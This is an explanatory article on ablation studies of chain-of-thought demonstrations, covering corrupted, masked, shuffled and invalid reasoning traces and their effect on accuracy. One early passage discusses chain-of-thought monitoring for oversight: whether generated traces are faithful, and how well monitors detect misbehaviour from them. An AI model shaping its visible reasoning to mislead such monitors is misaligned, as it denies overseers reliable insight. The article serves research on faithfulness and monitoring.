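# What ablating reasoning demonstrations shows about which parts of a reasoning trace matter

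## Reasoning demonstrations and how they are ablated

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It can often do an unfamiliar task, without further training, if the prompt includes a few solved examples before the new question. This is called few-shot prompting. In its simplest form, standard prompting, each example consists of a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of reasoning between the question and the answer, and named the method chain-of-thought prompting. Eight such examples, which they wrote by hand, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, from about 18% to about 57%.

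That result did not show what the examples contributed. The model might learn a way of reasoning from them, or they might only prompt it to write out steps it could already produce. Since 2022, researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by ablation, which means removing or corrupting one part of the examples to measure how much the result depends on it. Several groups found that accuracy fell surprisingly little, even when the reasoning in the examples no longer supported its conclusion, while others found large drops.

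One example that *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses in its ablations asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The written reasoning adds the chocolates, 32 + 42 = 74, subtracts the ones the sisters ate, 74 - 35 = 39, and gives 39 as the answer. A standard prompt would show the model only the question and the number 39. A chain-of-thought prompt contains several examples with written reasoning, followed by an unanswered question, such as how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. In Wei and colleagues' illustration, the model then writes that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9, whereas with standard prompting it answers 27.

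### Two traces and three questions

The experimenter wrote the sums about chocolates in the prompt, and they stay the same whatever question follows. The model wrote the sums about apples in its continuation. The worked example in the prompt is called a demonstration, or "exemplar". The reasoning inside it is the demonstrated trace, which many researchers call a rationale, and the reasoning that the model produces for the new question is the generated trace.

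Discussions of chain of thought often conflate three questions that call for different experiments. The first is what a model must be shown before it reasons well, which experimenters test by damaging the demonstrated trace and counting correct answers to new questions. The second is what the model's answer depends on in the trace it writes. To test this, they edit the generated trace and check whether the answer changes. The third is what an overseer can learn by reading the generated trace. For this, they give the trace to a human or automated reader and count how often the reader correctly identifies what the model did.

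A model can benefit from writing out its reasoning even when the prompt contains no worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 no demonstrations and began its answer with "Let's think step by step". This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Evidence that a model can do without a good demonstrated trace is therefore not evidence that the trace it generates has no effect on its answer.

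The question about overseers now matters in practice. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, for investment in monitors that read a model's trace and flag signs of misbehaviour. Their argument concerned reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before answering. They warned that a trace produced by merely prompting an ordinary model is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes. The early ablation studies prompted ordinary models, so they provide only indirect evidence about monitoring. Korbak and colleagues also listed, as separate items for research, perturbing a trace to see whether the output changes and measuring directly how much misbehaviour a monitor catches.

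Faithfulness is how far a generated trace reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, in this case from its generated trace.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. On their account, a reader's approval is not a test of faithfulness. Monitorability, however, does depend on the reader. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors when such a monitor detects it more accurately than a baseline on held-out cases. In one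 of their tests, a jury of three language models graded another model's analyses of security flaws. Although the jury had the code, the trace and the correct answer, its grades matched those of human experts on only 42% of the analyses, compared with 53% for a rule that calls every analysis correct. A jury could fail in this way even if the traces were perfectly faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also separates the two properties. It proposes scores for whether a human can follow a trace and whether the trace contains all the reasoning the answer needed, and leaves faithfulness to other evaluations.

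### The precedent in classification

Researchers corrupted demonstrations in simpler tasks before applying the method to reasoning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied classification and multiple-choice problems, where a demonstration is a text with a label, such as a film review marked "positive". They placed sixteen demonstrations in the prompt and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They compared performance with correct and random labels on up to 26 datasets with 12 models (six language models, each with two ways of scoring an answer). For nearly all models, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points.

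Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the task's own texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. When Min and colleagues stopped pairing texts with labels, the models did little or no better than they did without demonstrations. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels exist, what sort of text to expect and what format to follow, and that the model has already learned the link between text and label during training.

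Later work narrowed the finding. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, showed that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct labels and entirely wrong ones. The type of corruption also matters. Inverted labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent pattern that a capable model can pick up. When Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, inverted every label, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all the demonstrations the same label and tested six small models on items from the other class. Accuracy dropped to 12% or lower. The original result still holds for random labels, which do little harm on average on tasks that the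 models can largely do already.

This work inspired Wang and colleagues, whose team included Min, to ask the same question about reasoning. Extending the question is more complicated than it looks because a reasoning trace, unlike a label, has multiple parts.

### Ways to damage a trace

Wang and colleagues divided the trace into bridging objects and a language template. Bridging objects are the numbers, equations or entities that a solver must go through to reach the answer. In Leah's case, these are the numbers and the two sums. The language template is the wording around them that gives their meaning, such as that 74 is the sisters' total and 35 is what they ate. An experimenter can damage either part without changing the other, usually in one of five ways.

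| Ablation | What the experimenter does | Leah's trace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes part of the trace | Only the two equations remain, with no words |
| Mask | Overwrites part of it with a placeholder | The words remain, with "XXX" in place of every number |
| Substitute | Brings in material from elsewhere | 19 + 31 = 50 and 50 - 29 = 21, under a question that still gives 32, 42 and 35 |
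| Shuffle | Changes the order | 74 - 35 = 39 comes before 32 + 42 = 74 |
| Falsify | Makes a step wrong | 32 + 42 = 75 |

Wei and colleagues used the first two in the paper that introduced the method. One prompt kept the equation and dropped the prose. Another replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The dots tested whether extra computation alone could explain the improvement, since a model performs a round of computation for every piece of text it writes and so does more computation if it writes more before answering.

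Wang and colleagues studied three properties of a trace. Validity is whether the steps logically support the answer, and they removed it by writing steps that don't. Relevance is whether the trace uses the numbers, names and relations in its own question, and they removed it by substituting others. Coherence is whether the steps are ordered so that later ones can build on earlier ones, and they removed it by shuffling.

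These operations usually change more than their names suggest. When Wang and colleagues replaced Leah's numbers, they kept the arithmetic consistent, so the demonstration ended at 21, which is the wrong answer to its question. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the irrelevant numbers or the wrong answer. Falsification involves a similar choice. If the first step becomes 32 + 42 = 75, the experimenter can carry the error through and finish at 40, or keep the correct answer of 39, in which case the last step no longer follows from the one before. Deletion also shortens the trace, so a masked version that keeps the original length is a useful comparison.

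### Controls and the retained gain

The accuracy that a model reaches with damaged demonstrations means little by itself. One obvious comparison is with the intact demonstrations. Standard prompting supplies another: it keeps the same questions and answers and leaves out the traces, so the difference between it and the full prompt is the improvement that the demonstrated reasoning brings. The share of this improvement that survives an ablation is the retained gain:

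retained gain = (ablated - standard) / (full - standard)

where each term is an accuracy on the same test questions.

In an invented example, a model scores 20% with standard prompting, 60% with full demonstrations and 50% with damaged ones. The score with damaged demonstrations is 83% of the full score (50/60). Measured from the 20% baseline, however, the full reasoning traces added 40 points and the damaged ones added 30, so 75% of the gain remains. The gap between these two measures grows with the damage. If an ablation lowered accuracy to 20%, a third of the score would remain but none of the gain. Readers therefore need to check which measure a published figure uses. The "over 80-90%" that Wang and colleagues report for invalid reasoning is a share of the score.

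Earlier work on labels used similar measures. Min and colleagues reported that always-wrong labels preserved 92% to 100% of the improvement from demonstrations in three of the four combinations of model and task they examined. Yoo and colleagues defined a ratio for the share of the improvement lost when labels are random, using a prompt with no demonstrations as the baseline. One minus their ratio has the same form as the retained gain, except that the retained gain uses standard prompting as its baseline.

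The ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. If standard prompting gives 50% and full demonstrations give 52%, one percentage point is half the gain, so a few test questions can determine whether an ablation looks harmless or severe. The ratio can also fall below zero if the ablated demonstrations do worse than standard prompting, or rise above 100% if they do better than the full demonstrations.

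A less obvious weakness appears only with a further control, zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains no demonstrations, with or without an instruction to reason step by step. Wei and colleagues did not report one. Kojima and colleagues did, and their figures for text-davinci-002 allow a revealing calculation:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no instruction | 10.4% | 17.7% |
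| Standard prompting, eight demonstrations | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, eight demonstrations | 48.7% | 93.0% |

The five-word instruction can be treated as the most drastic ablation possible, one that deletes every demonstration. It retains (40.7 - 15.6) / (48.7 - 15.6), or 76%, of the gain on GSM8K, and also 76% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems. A damaged demonstration that retains three quarters of the gain on these tests may therefore contribute only a cue to write out steps. Only the gain retained above that level is evidence that the model drew something more from the demonstration.

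The same control can show that demonstrations hurt performance when this isn't apparent from the other baselines. Kojima and colleagues tried demonstrations from a multiple-choice test of common sense on the MultiArith problems. The model scored 27.0%, far below the 78.7% it had scored with the instruction alone. Compared only with the 17.7% it reached with an empty prompt, the demonstrations would seem to have helped modestly.

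The zero-shot comparison matters even more for more recent models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, among others, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The models generally did at least as well with only an instruction to reason step by step as they did with eight demonstrations added. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still benefited from demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues also traced part of the apparent benefit to scoring software that took the last number in the output as the answer. Without demonstrations, the models often put their answers in a different format, and the software marked correct answers wrong.

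In most of the settings tested, overwriting the words of the demonstrations with "XXX" or shuffling them did not lower the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy much. Measured against standard prompting, the retained gain could then be close to 100%, because a model that writes out its steps will usually beat one that gives only answers. But the models did just as well with no trace in the prompt, so such a result would not show that they had extracted the useful part of a damaged trace.

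## Experiments that delete or replace parts of the demonstration

Wei and colleagues considered three simpler explanations for why worked reasoning in a prompt raises accuracy. The model might benefit only from writing down an equation and then evaluating it. It might benefit from the extra computation of a longer output. Or the demonstrated reasoning might help the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case it would do just as well answering first and explaining afterwards.

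### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues tested each explanation with a different altered prompt. They used the equation-only prompt for the first and the row of dots for the second. For the third, they moved the full trace after the answer. They ran these prompts on PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy in percent, averaged over five orderings of the demonstrations. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are collections of word problems that generally take fewer steps than those in GSM8K.

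| Each demonstration contains | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (standard prompting) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Full trace, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then full trace | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

On GSM8K, all three altered prompts did slightly worse than standard prompting, so they retained none of the gain. The equation prompt did much better on the easier datasets, retaining 78% of the gain on SVAMP, 89% on ASDiv and 47% on MAWPS. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to problem complexity, because a model can turn a one-step problem directly into an equation but cannot do so with the more complicated problems in GSM8K.

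Their example is a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. After demonstrations with equations only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. It took 25% of the minutes instead of 25% of the points. It also miscalculated, because the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. After full demonstrations, LaMDA calculated the second period's score first (4 x 1.25 = 5) and then added the two scores. The example illustrates how prose steps help the model work out what to calculate and break the calculation into parts it can manage.

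The dots had almost no effect on other kinds of task either. When the task was to join the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn", full traces raised LaMDA's accuracy from 5.8% to 77.5%, while dots raised it to 7.2%. Extra output alone is evidently not enough, at least for a model that has only seen dots in a prompt. But the dots did not fully match the computation a full trace allows, because the row of dots was only as long as the equation and a full trace is longer. Later experiments test the question more directly by replacing the model's own reasoning with filler.

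Moving the reasoning after the answer is the most informative of the three changes because it separates the effect of reading a trace from the effect of writing one. LaMDA's prompt still contained all the demonstrated reasoning, but the model had to answer before writing any of its own. The demonstrated reasoning helped only when the model reasoned before answering. With the answer first, LaMDA's accuracy on the last-letter task was 0.0%. On a task that tracks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, accuracy was 50.2%, about chance, compared with 99.6% when the reasoning came first.

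Every ablation of a demonstration is hard to interpret because the model also copies the format of the demonstration, such as equations or dots, in its own trace. When accuracy falls, the demonstration may have failed to convey something the model needed, or it may have led the model to write a less useful trace.

Wei and colleagues also tested valid rewrites of their demonstration traces. Two other members of the team wrote their own traces for the same eight questions, and LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 15.5% with one set and 17.6% with the other. A deliberately concise version lowered it to 11.1%. The three rewrites thus retained 115%, 142% and 59% of the original gain. On a model that gains as little as LaMDA does, an ablation that retains 60% may therefore do no more harm than a change of style.

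### Symbols, patterns and text

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) carried out a much larger set of deletions and replacements in *Text and Patterns*. They divided a trace into symbols, patterns and text. Symbols are the items the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or the names of athletes. Patterns are either combinations of symbols and operators, such as 5 + 4 = 9, or sentence structures that recur across demonstrations. Text is everything else. In arithmetic, symbols and patterns together roughly correspond to the bridging objects of Wang and colleagues, and text to their language template.

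Their method, which they call counterfactual prompting, changes one component while keeping the others fixed. They applied it to four tasks and used standard prompting ("direct" prompting in their paper) as the baseline. Most of their analysis concerns PaLM-62B, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). They chose it because Wei and colleagues' results suggested it was the smallest version to gain substantially on a range of reasoning tasks.

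| Task | Test questions | Demonstrated trace | Standard prompting | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Sentences with equations | 10.11% | 27.37% |
| Sports: is a sentence about an athlete plausible? | 980 | The athlete's sport, then the sport the activity belongs to | 71.08% | 93.67% |
| Dates: what is the date after a given interval? | 349 | The known date, then a calculation | 31.61% | 45.18% |
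| Sorting a list of single digits | 500 | The digits in order, joined by "<" | 46.0% | 60.6% |

Symbols, patterns and text are easiest to separate in GSM8K. In one demonstration, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The trace states that he started with 5, that the gifts make 4 more, and that 5 + 4 = 9. The numbers are the symbols, the equation is the pattern, and the words about Shawn and his toys are the text. In the sports task, the pattern is the sentence structure, which is hard to remove without also changing the text. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh dealt with this by mixing differently worded traces in one prompt so that no single structure recurred. They use the same name for this as for deleting an equation, although it is a weaker operation.

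The following table shows PaLM-62B's results on GSM8K, averaged over three orderings of the demonstrations. The retained gains are calculated from those averages.

| Change to the demonstrations | Accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals in place of whole numbers | 28.20% | 105% |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.70% | 90% |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 4 = 7 | 24.39% | 83% |
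| Unusual word order | 23.22% | 76% |
| Equations removed | 21.46% | 66% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 17.01% | 40% |
| People and objects that do not match the question | 16.60% | 38% |
| All numbers deleted | 11.98% | 11% |
| Words shuffled across sentences | 10.84% | 4% |
| Equations alone | 10.01% | -1% |
| A valid trace from a different problem | 2.98% | -41% |

The changes that did little harm left most of the wording in place. One replaced the numbers with Greek letters, so that Shawn starts with α toys, gets λ more and ends up with π. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.32). Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also compared the results of the Greek-letter prompt and the full one using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.48, so the two prompts often succeeded on different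 questions.

Using decimals in the demonstrations did not help the model with decimals in the test, as it should have if the model learned from demonstrations how to handle particular kinds of numbers. This is another sign that the type of number mattered little. Of the 124 test questions that contained a decimal, the model answered 26 correctly with both prompts, another 18 with only the original prompt, and 6 with only the decimal prompt.

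Removing the equations had a very different effect from keeping only the equations. Two thirds of the gain remained without equations, partly because some of the arithmetic was still in the text. Shawn's trace, for example, still mentioned the 4 extra toys. Some of the errors made without equations suggest what equations contribute. When asked for the weight of a mastiff 44 times as heavy as a 5-pound dog, PaLM-62B answered 216 pounds instead of 220. When asked the cost of a course of physical therapy, it counted the 12 sessions and gave that number as the answer.

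Demonstrations reduced to equations alone lost the entire gain, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding for LaMDA on the same problems. When a question asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, PaLM-62B added the animals and answered 17. With full demonstrations, it gave each dog and cat four legs and each bird two, and answered 48. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that text and patterns depend on each other, because the text brings out facts that the question leaves unstated and the equations use those facts. They picked these examples from questions on which only the full prompt succeeded, so the examples illustrate the idea but cannot show how often it applies.

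The paper calls agreement between question and trace crucial because demonstrations with mismatched people and objects scored low. For example, Shawn's question about toys came with a trace about Teddy and his cookies. However, only the main model showed this damage. The table below gives retained gains in brackets. Codex is an OpenAI model for writing code, and PaLM-540B is the largest PaLM.

| GSM8K | PaLM-62B | PaLM-540B | text-davinci-002 | Codex |
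|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 10.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 20.8% |
| Full traces | 27.4% | 60.8% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Wrong equations | 24.4% (83%) | 63.5% (105%) | 52.4% (118%) | 65.5% (100%) |
| Equations removed | 21.5% (66%) | 53.9% (87%) | 37.8% (70%) | 33.3% (28%) |
| Mismatched people and objects | 16.6% (38%) | 51.1% (81%) | 49.8% (109%) | 59.0% (85%) |

Wrong equations did little or no harm to any of the four models. Mismatched people and objects removed most of PaLM-62B's gain but at most a fifth of the other models' gains. The effect of removing equations ranged from mild for PaLM-540B to severe for Codex. Some of these differences will be noise, since OpenAI's usage limits meant fewer runs on its models, and text-davinci-002's accuracy with full traces varied with the order of the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Even so, only the finding about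 wrong equations holds for every model on this task.

### When the question changes along with the trace

Wang and colleagues objected that most of these altered traces were still correct, because Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had altered the questions to match. For example, Shawn started with α toys in both the question and the trace, so the trace was a correct solution to an algebra problem. Such a demonstration shows that models can do without familiar numbers, but not that they can do without correct reasoning.

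The objection applies to the replacement of symbols, but not to the wrong equations or Teddy's cookies. The equation 5 + 4 = 7 is false whatever the question, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh introduced the cookies to conflict with the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier work included incorrect calculations but considered them a limited way of making a trace wrong. In their own experiments, they made the logic of the traces invalid throughout.

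Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the traces but not in the questions. Text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.5% to 27.5%, keeping 37% of the gain over standard prompting. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had tested the same model with the numbers replaced in both the questions and the traces, using Greek letters in one prompt and decimals in another, and both prompts did at least as well as the unaltered one. The wrong final answers in Wang and colleagues' version may explain part of the difference, but the match between question and trace matters more than the numbers themselves.

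The sports results in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's own paper support the same conclusion, although the paper does not make this comparison. In two of its prompts, the trace says that one Adair Foster is a basketball player and falsely claims that juggling paper cups is part of basketball. PaLM-62B scored 79.72% when the question in the prompt was also about Foster and paper cups. It scored 69.18%, slightly below standard prompting, when the question was still about Jamal Murray, a real basketball player.

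### What the attention weights can support

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh examined attention in PaLM-62B for further evidence that the exact symbols are unimportant. Attention is the set of weights a language model assigns to earlier pieces of text as it processes each new one. For each piece of the prompt, they recorded the largest weight it received while the model worked on a question, then averaged these values over questions. Plots of the averages for the original prompt and the prompt with placeholders looked nearly identical on all four tasks, so they inferred that the model was presumably solving the problems in a similar way with both prompts.

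The paper's own accuracy figures give a reason to doubt the inference. On the date task, replacing every date with the word "DATE" lowered average accuracy from 45.18% to 36.58%, removing more than half of the gain, but the attention plots were also nearly identical. Attention can therefore stay similar even when accuracy drops substantially. Similar attention is also expected when two prompts share almost all their words in almost the same positions.

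The method also has limits. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh set all but the largest attention weights to zero to reduce noise, and their main plots average over the model's layers, though they found the same similarity in individual layers. They could examine only PaLM because they could access OpenAI's models only through an interface that returned text. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's output at all. To test whether the model used a particular number, an experimenter would have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changed.

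### False facts about sports and larger numbers in sorting

Wrong equations hardly affected accuracy on arithmetic, but false statements greatly reduced it on the sports task. The altered trace described Jamal Murray as a soccer player and "perfect from the line", a basketball expression, as part of soccer. PaLM-62B's accuracy dropped from 93.67% to 46.02%, far below the 71.08% of standard prompting, for a retained gain of -111%.

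Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's detailed results do not support their suggestion that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers. They based it on the 46.02% score, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. But over three orderings of the demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 43.54% to 52.84% and averaged 48.50%, which is about chance. Accuracy did collapse, with Codex falling from 98.3% to 53.5% and text-davinci-002 from 82.1% to 66.2%, slightly below its score with standard prompting.

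PaLM-62B imitated the prompt's false statements as well as its format. It still wrote one sentence assigning the athlete to a sport and another assigning the activity to one, but the sports were often wrong. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh print ten outputs in which this prompt happened to produce the right answer where the original prompt had failed. Eight contain at least one wrong sport. One calls the hockey player Mathew Barzal a basketball player, then correctly rejects the sentence about him for an unrelated reason.

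Why would a model copy false facts about sports and not false sums? Another of their experiments offers a clue. They replaced different parts of the sports trace with placeholders:

| Replaced with a placeholder | Accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| The activity | 92.11% | 93% |
| The athlete | 85.9% | 66% |
| The sport | 64.59% | -29% |
| All three | 52.96% | -80% |

The question names the athlete and the activity, so the model can copy them, but it has to recall the sport. When the demonstrations contained a placeholder instead of a sport, PaLM-62B wrote that Norman Powell was "a SPORT1 player" and that a blocking foul was part of "SPORT2", and wrongly judged the sentence implausible. Its trace had the right form but lacked the facts needed to answer the question. In Shawn's problem, by comparison, everything needed to calculate the right total is still there when the stated total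 is wrong. The model's sensitivity to a falsehood may therefore depend on whether it can work out the correct information from the question or has to recall it.

An experiment on word order supports the same conclusion. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh rewrote traces in the style of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "A basketball player Jamal Murray is". This removed a quarter of the gain on GSM8K and all of it on the sports and date tasks. In the sports task, the new order meant the model had to name the sport before the athlete.

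On the sorting task, by contrast, using larger integers in the demonstrations, such as 11 < 23 < 34, unexpectedly raised accuracy on single-digit lists from 60.6% to 80.0%, a retained gain of 233%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh explain that the original demonstrations were ambiguous. The prompt did not specify that the task was sorting, and PaLM-62B often just wrote the digits from 1 to 9 in order, regardless of the list. Using numbers with gaps between them ruled out that interpretation.

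The size of the improvement is uncertain. The prompt with larger integers scored 91.2%, 66.4% and 86.8% across three orderings, and their significance test did not distinguish it from the original prompt (p = 0.33). Another sorting result reverses when averaged over three orderings. Their main table gives 45.0% for demonstrations in descending order, which they count as having no pattern, and they use this score to argue that patterns are necessary. The average for these demonstrations is 79.27%, well above the original prompt's score.

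A small follow-up supports their explanation better than the headline figure does. They wrote one set of demonstrations in which every sorted list began with 1 and another in which every list began with 2, then tested PaLM-62B on equal numbers of both kinds of list. With the first set, the model solved 80% of the lists that began with 1 and none that began with 2. With the second, it solved none that began with 1 and 68.89% of those that began with 2. With a mixture of both, it solved 91.1% and 84.4%, respectively. All the demonstrations were correct, but only the mixed set showed which features of the examples were part of the task.

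### Showing what to write or how to solve

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the steps in a demonstration may act mainly as a "beacon" that indicates what to reproduce in the output, more than they teach a model how to solve the task. The sorting and sports results fit this description well, as do some of the outputs after mismatched demonstrations. One question concerned a woman who had $36, bought a sweater for $11, gave her brother $4 and saved the rest. PaLM-62B borrowed apples from the demonstrations and began with 36 of them in a basket, but it subtracted 11 and then 4, as the question required, and correctly arrived at 21.

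The arithmetic results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the changes that didn't hurt accuracy left the method visible. In the trace that ends with 5 + 4 = 7, the words still show that two gifts of 2 make 4 more toys and that these are added to the first 5. Only the last calculation is wrong, and PaLM-62B could already do such sums. Replacing the numbers with Greek letters kept the operations, much as a textbook states a general method. A model that learns how to solve problems from its demonstrations could have learned from these.

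Accuracy dropped to 2.98% when the demonstrations paired questions with valid traces from other problems, even though those traces contained sound reasoning in the usual format. This result is hard to explain on either reading. A model that learned general methods from good examples should have done better, and so should a model that needed only the format. The traces had no connection to the questions they followed, and PaLM-62B likewise wrote reasoning unrelated to the question it was given. So if a demonstration shows a model what to write, it must also show the model that its reasoning should address the question.

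Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh reasoned that if a trace mainly needs to indicate what to write, a shorter one should work as well. When they pruned the demonstrations, PaLM-62B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 51.3% on dates and from 93.7% to 94.6% on sports. They found no systematic way to shorten the existing GSM8K traces, so they used different questions with shorter solutions. The small improvement there, from 27.4% to 29.1%, could come from the new questions, and Codex did slightly worse with them. LaMDA had also lost accuracy on GSM8K when Wei and colleagues made their traces more concise.

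Neither set of experiments includes a zero-shot control. For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's prompt without equations retained 70% of the gain, slightly less than the 76% retained by Kojima and colleagues' instruction alone. The two experiments had somewhat different baselines, but their results leave open whether the words remaining in the demonstrations did more than cue the model to write out its steps.

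## Experiments that keep the form but make the reasoning invalid

Wang and colleagues went further than Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who had used wrong equations, by making the solution method wrong. They argued that if a model learns how to reason from its demonstrations, such traces should help little and might make it perform worse than it does with standard prompting.

### Writing an invalid trace

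For arithmetic, they used Wei and colleagues' eight demonstrations for GSM8K. For factual questions, they used four demonstrations written for Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. In one of these demonstrations, the task is to name the grandchild of Dambar Shah. The valid trace goes from Dambar to his child, Krishna Shah, and then to Krishna's child, Rudra Shah.

Wang and colleagues edited the original traces slightly so that each began by restating facts from its question. This hardly affected accuracy, which went from 48.1% to 48.5% on GSM8K. They then kept the opening facts and rewrote everything after them by hand. Leah's trace changed as follows:

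| Part of the trace | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Opening facts | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister 42 | The same |
| First calculation | 32 + 42 = 74, the sisters' total | 42 - 32 = 10, how many more the sister had |
| After they eat 35 | 74 - 35 = 39 | 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 - 6 = 39 |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

Every calculation in the invalid trace is correct, and so is the final answer, but the steps don't justify it. The difference between the sisters' shares doesn't help work out how many chocolates are left, there is no reason to add the 35 they ate, and the 6 doesn't come from the problem or any earlier step. In Shawn's 5 + 4 = 7, by contrast, the plan was sound but the arithmetic was wrong.

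The other seven arithmetic traces follow the same pattern. All their sums are true, and all but one end with the right answer. The exception, about a man who loses some golf balls, ends with 37 left instead of 33. Wrong answers are more common in the invalid factual traces, where two of the four end with one. The trace about Dambar Shah goes from the king to his kingdom, then to its founder, and then to a child of the founder, whom it calls Rudra Shah, which is the correct answer.

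Wang and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on all of Bamboogle and on 800 randomly chosen GSM8K questions. They scored both the final answers and the steps, because a model can reason correctly until the last line and get the answer wrong, or reason badly and happen to get it right. For GSM8K, they took the numbers that a solver has to derive, such as Leah's 74, from the dataset's worked solutions and measured recall, the share of those numbers that appeared in the model's trace. They also calculated F1, which additionally penalises a trace for numbers that don't belong in the solution. For Bamboogle, they marked the intermediate names by hand. They also scored its final answers with F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that partly matches the correct one.

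### How much of the gain survived

The model scored 15.4% on GSM8K with standard prompting, 48.5% with valid traces and 39.5% with invalid ones. The score with invalid traces is 81% of the score with valid ones, hence the lower end of Wang and colleagues' "over 80-90%". Compared with standard prompting, valid traces added 33.1 points and invalid traces added 24.1, which is 73% of the gain. On Bamboogle, the gain from invalid traces was 76% as large as the gain from valid ones.

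The upper end of their range comes from scoring the intermediate steps. Recall of the intermediate numbers fell from 43.9% to 39.8% with the invalid prompt, which therefore kept 91% of it. Standard prompting produces no written steps, so there is no baseline score to subtract.

The nine-point drop in accuracy is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so valid reasoning in the demonstrations did help this model's arithmetic, though less than most people would have guessed. Exactly one of the two prompts succeeded on 196 of the 800 questions: the valid prompt on 134 and the invalid prompt on 62. If validity made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. Wang and colleagues emphasise the 62, which they take as further evidence that the validity of the demonstrations has no strong connection with the quality of the model's predictions. The drop was about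 the same for questions that needed few steps and questions that needed many. On Bamboogle, the corresponding split was 14 to 6, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues did not include a zero-shot control, but Kojima and colleagues' result for the same model can stand in for one, since the two groups' scores nearly matched under both standard prompting and full demonstrations. The model scored 40.7% with only the instruction to think step by step, slightly more than with eight invalid demonstrations.

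This helps explain the result, because text-davinci-002 could already reason at about this level without any examples, and the invalid traces did not stop it from doing so. Validity also looks more important in this comparison than it does from the 73% figure. Valid demonstrations raised accuracy about eight points above the instruction alone, while demonstrations with invalid reasoning gave no improvement over it.

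### Irrelevant and disordered traces

The invalid traces were still relevant and coherent. The trace for Leah's problem was about her, her sister and the chocolates, and each step built on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues removed relevance and coherence one at a time, from the bridging objects, the wording, or both.

When the numbers and wording both come from elsewhere, the answer to Leah's question is about Patricia, who is growing her hair to donate it and needs 21 more inches. In Leah's fully shuffled trace, the sisters have already eaten some of the chocolates in the first sentence, and only then does Leah start with 39.

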